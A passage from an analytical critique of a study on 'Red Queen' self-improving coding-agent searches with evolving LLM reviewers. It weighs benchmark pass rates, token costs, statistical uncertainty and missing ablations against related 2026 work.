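Suspending a reviewer and relying on tests harms a search only if the review score leads to better coders. To check for this effect, Iacob and colleagues also ran a baseline search on each coding benchmark. The baseline, HGM-H, combines the Huxley machine's rules for choosing versions with HyperAgents, an earlier system whose editing agent can rewrite itself. They say the Red Queen machine adds the review score to this baseline.

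### Pass rates and search costs

On each benchmark, the two searches used the same language model. Iacob and colleagues then ran the winning coders on held-out tasks and tested their patches. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, assuming each evolved coder had one attempt per task.

| Benchmark and effort | Red Queen coder | Baseline coder | Unmodified GPT-6 Astra |
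|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, low | 119 of 166 (71.7%) | 116 of 166 (69.9%) | – |
| DeepSWE, low | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 68.8% |
| DeepSWE, medium | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 22 of 28 (78.6%) | 76.8% |
| DeepSWE, high | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 83.0% |

The last column averages four attempts per task with mini-SWE-agent, the simple controlling program that both DeepSWE searches started from. Both searches ran their coders at low effort, so the improvements seem to carry over to higher effort. At high effort, though, the Red Queen coder leads the unmodified model by less than one task. These 28 tasks are easier than the full benchmark. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra passes 83.0 percent of them but 73.2 percent of all 113, so we can't compare the evolved coders' scores with published scores on the full benchmark.

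On Polyglot, the Red Queen search used 26 to 42 percent fewer tokens than the baseline. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues attribute this to reviews using few tokens. But they count tokens only until the winning coder first reached its highest best-belief. Both searches had the same budget of 12,288 evaluations, and someone running a new search wouldn't know to stop when the eventual winner peaked.

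On DeepSWE, the Red Queen search used 587 million tokens to produce its winner, 37 percent more than the baseline's 429 million. About 90 percent of the difference went into training runs that the editing agents requested. The baseline continued to 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coder, so the extra tokens didn't close the performance gap.

### How easily luck could produce the gaps

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two coders overlap almost completely on Polyglot (64 to 78 percent for the Red Queen coder and 63 to 76 percent for the baseline's coder). On DeepSWE at low effort, the intervals are 64 to 92 percent for the Red Queen coder and 57 to 87 percent for the baseline's coder.

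Both coders attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise. Iacob and colleagues don't publish those results, but we can work out the best case for the Red Queen coder. On Polyglot, the evidence would be strongest if the coders' results differed on only three tasks and the Red Queen coder solved all three. If the coders were equally good, one or the other would still solve all three a quarter of the time. On DeepSWE, the best case is two such tasks, and one or the other would solve both half the time. The leads at medium and high effort add little, because the same two tasks could account for all of them.

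The lead over unmodified GPT-6 Astra at low effort is larger, at 23 tasks against an average of 19.25. If attempts are independent, the margin of error on that 3.75-task difference is at most about 4.6 tasks, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. The baseline coder also beat the unmodified model, so part of that improvement doesn't require a reviewer.

These calculations cover only luck in the final tests. Luck also affects the search, and Iacob and colleagues ran only one search per method on each coding benchmark. Two different lineages in the Red Queen search reached 119 tasks on Polyglot, which suggests that the winner's result wasn't a one-off. But both came from the same archive, so they don't show what a second search would find.

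In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) repeated such a search 12 times, using the Huxley machine's selection rule on Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The winners' scores on 145 held-out tasks had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. If the searches of Iacob and colleagues vary as much, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 1.8 points about three quarters of the time. Having an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points would then take more than 70 searches per method.

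The variation may be smaller in other setups. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) repeated a Huxley search three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the winners scored 64, 64 and 66 percent on Polyglot. Even if scores varied that little (a standard deviation of 1.2 points), luck would produce a gap of at least 1.8 points in nearly three out of ten comparisons.

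### The reviewers that came before the winner

On DeepSWE, we can also ask whether the review score was informative enough to have caused the gain. Before the winning coder appeared, the reviewer was replaced three times, at 47, 160 and 309 million tokens. Iacob and colleagues' table of verdicts lists the reviewers that followed the starting one in the order they took over, so its first three rows should be the reviewers from these replacements.

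Those three judges accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they reviewed. They rejected 18 of all 419 patches, and 17 of those 18 had passed the tests, so their verdicts can hardly have guided the search toward better coders.

The identification isn't certain, because former reviewers sometimes returned to the seat. The third replacement could have brought back the first of the three. That would make the case even weaker, since the two reviewers involved had accepted all 27 of the failing patches they judged. The counts also cover each reviewer's whole time in the seat, which may include patches judged after the winner appeared. The starting reviewer, which judged patches for the first 47 million tokens, has no such counts.

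Iacob and colleagues write in their main text that "this signal steers expansion", but in their appendix they write that every reviewer before the last gave the search "almost no signal". The last reviewer rejected many patches, but it started reviewing after the winning coder had been created, so it can't have influenced how that coder was written. It may have affected which existing coders the search tested further.

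A review's written reasoning could still have helped, even if the verdict was always "accept". The editing agent might have read a useful criticism in the training results and changed the coder in response. Iacob and colleagues don't measure how often this happened.

For Polyglot, they publish no breakdown of verdicts by test result. The timing suggests that the third replacement reviewer had little influence on Polyglot too. If the search numbered its workspaces in order of creation, its rule for adding them implies that this reviewer started no earlier than 2,048 evaluations into the search. The two best coders appeared after roughly 2,150 and 2,300 evaluations. The starting reviewer and the first two replacements would therefore have judged most of the patches that influenced the choice of those coders' ancestors.

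### What else could explain the gain

Work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly, since most edits changed both roles or code they share. For example, the same edit added the coder's task checklist and the two-call reviewer. The final edit in the winning DeepSWE lineage had the coder add regression tests, which check that a fixed bug doesn't return, and leave existing tests and calling code unchanged.

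The baseline produced similar ideas without a reviewer. The third edit in its winning lineage also allowed new regression tests, and a later one added a one-paragraph "contract map" to the coder's instructions. The Red Queen coder's two extra successes may therefore come from better wording or a better combination of the same ideas. Putting its instructions into the baseline coder and running the 28 tasks again several times would test this without another search.

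The second score may also have made the search more varied. Workspaces earned credit for accurate reviewers, so the search may have developed lineages that a test-only search would have neglected. Erasing old verdicts makes the estimate of each workspace less certain, so the search explores more. Either effect could have helped it avoid the baseline's plateau, even if the verdicts on patches were useless. In that case, a source of variety that needs less compute might work just as well.

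Extra training runs might also explain the difference. The Red Queen search had used 446 million tokens on them before its winner appeared, compared with 304 million for the baseline. But the baseline eventually used 664 million without finding a better coder, so the amount alone doesn't explain the difference. Which workspaces received the runs, and when, could still matter.

### The missing coding experiment

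Iacob and colleagues tested their method with parts removed only on papers and proofs. In the proof experiment, each search used Nemotron 3 Ultra and ran 1,024 evaluations. The full method's best prover averaged 3.60 points out of 7, compared with 3.14 without the adversarial pool. Two other searches never replaced the grader that guided them, and their provers averaged 3.05 and 2.64. The full method scored highest, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The two fixed-grader searches also differ by 0.41 points, nearly as much as the full method's 0.55-point lead over the better of them.

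The search that scored 3.05 is the most useful model for a coding experiment. Its prover and grader could both evolve, but the grader that provided the score stayed the same. Comparing five kinds of coding search would separate the possible causes:

| Search | Reviewer's code can evolve | Verdicts that count for coders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | none |
| Joint editing only | yes | none |
| Random verdicts | yes | random, at the usual acceptance rate |
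| Fixed reviewer | yes | the starting reviewer's |
| Full method | yes | the current reviewer's |

The evolving reviewers would still be graded on the anchor in every variant except the baseline. If the search using only joint editing found coders as good as the full method's, verdicts on patches would be unnecessary. If random verdicts did as well, the benefit would come from variety. If the full method beat the fixed reviewer, that would be evidence that replacing reviewers helps.

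Each search needs to be repeated. Running each kind of search five times, and stopping each run at 600 million tokens, would use 15 billion tokens, about five times as many as the full Red Queen search on DeepSWE. If results vary as much as Darzi and colleagues found, even five runs of each kind would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

Iacob and colleagues did repeat their searches in one experiment, in which agents write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran five searches with a fixed walking task and five in which obstacles gradually appeared. All five searches with obstacles produced robots that could jump, compared with three of the five without. Jumping was used only in the final test. This is some evidence that changing what a search rewards can help, but the experiment had no learned reviewer.

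### Whether review catches poor maintainability

Iacob and colleagues claim in their blog post that the reviewer catches maintainability problems that tests miss. If they are right, the Red Queen coders could be better than their test results show.

The blog post's evidence is a higher pass rate and lower token use, neither of which measures maintainability. Iacob and colleagues report no score for the evolved coders on FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether code is fit to merge, and no maintainers judged the patches.

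The claim also fits poorly with the Polyglot rules, under which a patch can't fail for style alone, and with the DeepSWE anchor, whose labels come only from tests. But a few of the rules Iacob and colleagues publish cover things the hidden tests don't check, such as whether a change is localized and whether its own tests are meaningful.

Some edits to the coders might make their patches easier to maintain anyway. One added an instruction for a Polyglot coder to preserve existing public interfaces, and the DeepSWE winner adds regression tests. But the baseline's coder may add regression tests too, so adding them doesn't depend on having a reviewer.

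Language models can raise useful points about maintainability in other settings. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined 54,791 comments that five coding agents left on pull requests in 342 Python projects. Core developers resolved most of the agents' feedback, especially comments on design and on how easy the code would be to change later. The best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was whether it included suggested code. They acted less often on long or complex comments. This suggests that maintainers take some of this advice seriously, although developers can resolve a comment without improving the code.

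Ren and colleagues' evolved agent reviewed its own patch for NodeBB, a forum program, and removed three leftover database files containing 15,710 lines without altering the code changes. A maintainer would prefer the cleaner patch. The final patch passed, but nobody had tested the earlier version, so the review may not have affected the test result.

A direct test of the claim could use patches that Iacob and colleagues already have. The two winning coders must both have passed at least 69 of the same Polyglot tasks. Maintainers could compare each pair of patches without knowing which coder wrote which. With 69 pairs, one coder would have to win about 44 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. DeepSWE's longer tasks would leave more room for differences in design, but only 16 such pairs are guaranteed at low effort.

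### Giving the review back to the coder

In these searches, the score depends only on whether the reviewer accepts a patch. A coder can use much more of the review if it can revise its work. In a revision loop published in July 2026, a reviewer explores the repository and works out the cause of the bug before reading the patch. The coder then uses the review to revise the patch. The loop's developers report that it raises the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by up to 29.4 percentage points.

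In the same study, the coder's success rate after revision was 3 percent with no review, 8 percent when it saw only the decision, and 21 percent when it saw the full review. With ideal guidance it was 32 percent. The reviews seem to come from a set filtered for correct decisions, so ordinary reviews would probably help less. Still, most of the benefit came from the explanation, which the Red Queen machine's review score leaves out.

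The same developers found that reviews are useful as training data. A small model trained on 2,000 examples of solved issues fixed 31.2 percent of test issues in one attempt. Adding 2,000 reviews raised this to 36.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since training on 3,000 solved issues without reviews raised the rate to 34.0 percent.

Poor feedback can make a coder worse. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests for a patch and another uses the results to revise it. A trained repair agent solved 68.3 percent of tasks without feedback. With tests from an untrained test writer, its success rate fell to 64.6 percent, a figure implied by the published differences. The rate was 72.6 percent with tests from a trained test writer and 77.6 percent with the benchmark's own tests. Feedback from running code is therefore useful only if the tests check the right behavior.

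### Judging changes to the agent itself

A reviewer can also judge a change to the coding agent before the agent attempts any tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, have a language model compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong existing versions, one pair at a time. They combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version *i* a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats version *j* at

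$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

A version with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75 percent of comparisons. The search uses the resulting ranking, along with benchmark results, to choose which versions to edit and test first. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while running a new agent on 50 tasks costs about six dollars.

With OpenAI's older o3-mini as the coding model, the best agent solved 35.1 percent of Polyglot after 30 edits, compared with 30.7 percent for the Darwin machine after 80. Three repeat searches scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, which is better evidence than a single search. But the system also keeps editing while earlier versions are still being tested, so the judge may account for only part of the gain. The final score also includes the 50 tasks used during the search.

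Darzi and colleagues predict the value of an edit with a simple formula instead of a language model. The formula uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. Its predictions were only weakly related to measured success (rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34). With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, searches using the formula found agents that averaged 65.2 percent over 12 runs, against 64.0 percent for the Huxley rule with the same number of evaluations. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the formula's advantage over the Huxley rule was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Even with 12 searches per method, it was unclear whether the formula was better.

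Ren and colleagues compared judges with tests more directly. In each round, their system makes seven separately edited copies of an agent. A language model then reads the changes and combines the compatible ones into a new version without running it on any tasks. They also tried using either a judge or test results to choose one of the seven copies. The table gives the success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

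| How the next version is made | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no edits | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Language model chooses one copy | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Pairwise judging chooses one copy | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Test results choose one copy | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Language model combines changes | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

Choosing by test results gave the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, but those tests came from the same 60 tasks as the final score. The combined version did best on the other two benchmarks. The three methods that choose one copy had only one run each, while the last row averages three runs. Even so, the judges' choices led to large gains on SWE-bench Pro without using any task results.

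The drop to 46 percent on Polyglot suggests that a judge can favor changes that help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Ren and colleagues also relied on automatic checks that each new version compiled, imported its modules correctly and met basic requirements. Without these checks, the combining method averaged 59.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3 percent on Verified and 45.3 percent on Polyglot, all below the starting agent's scores.
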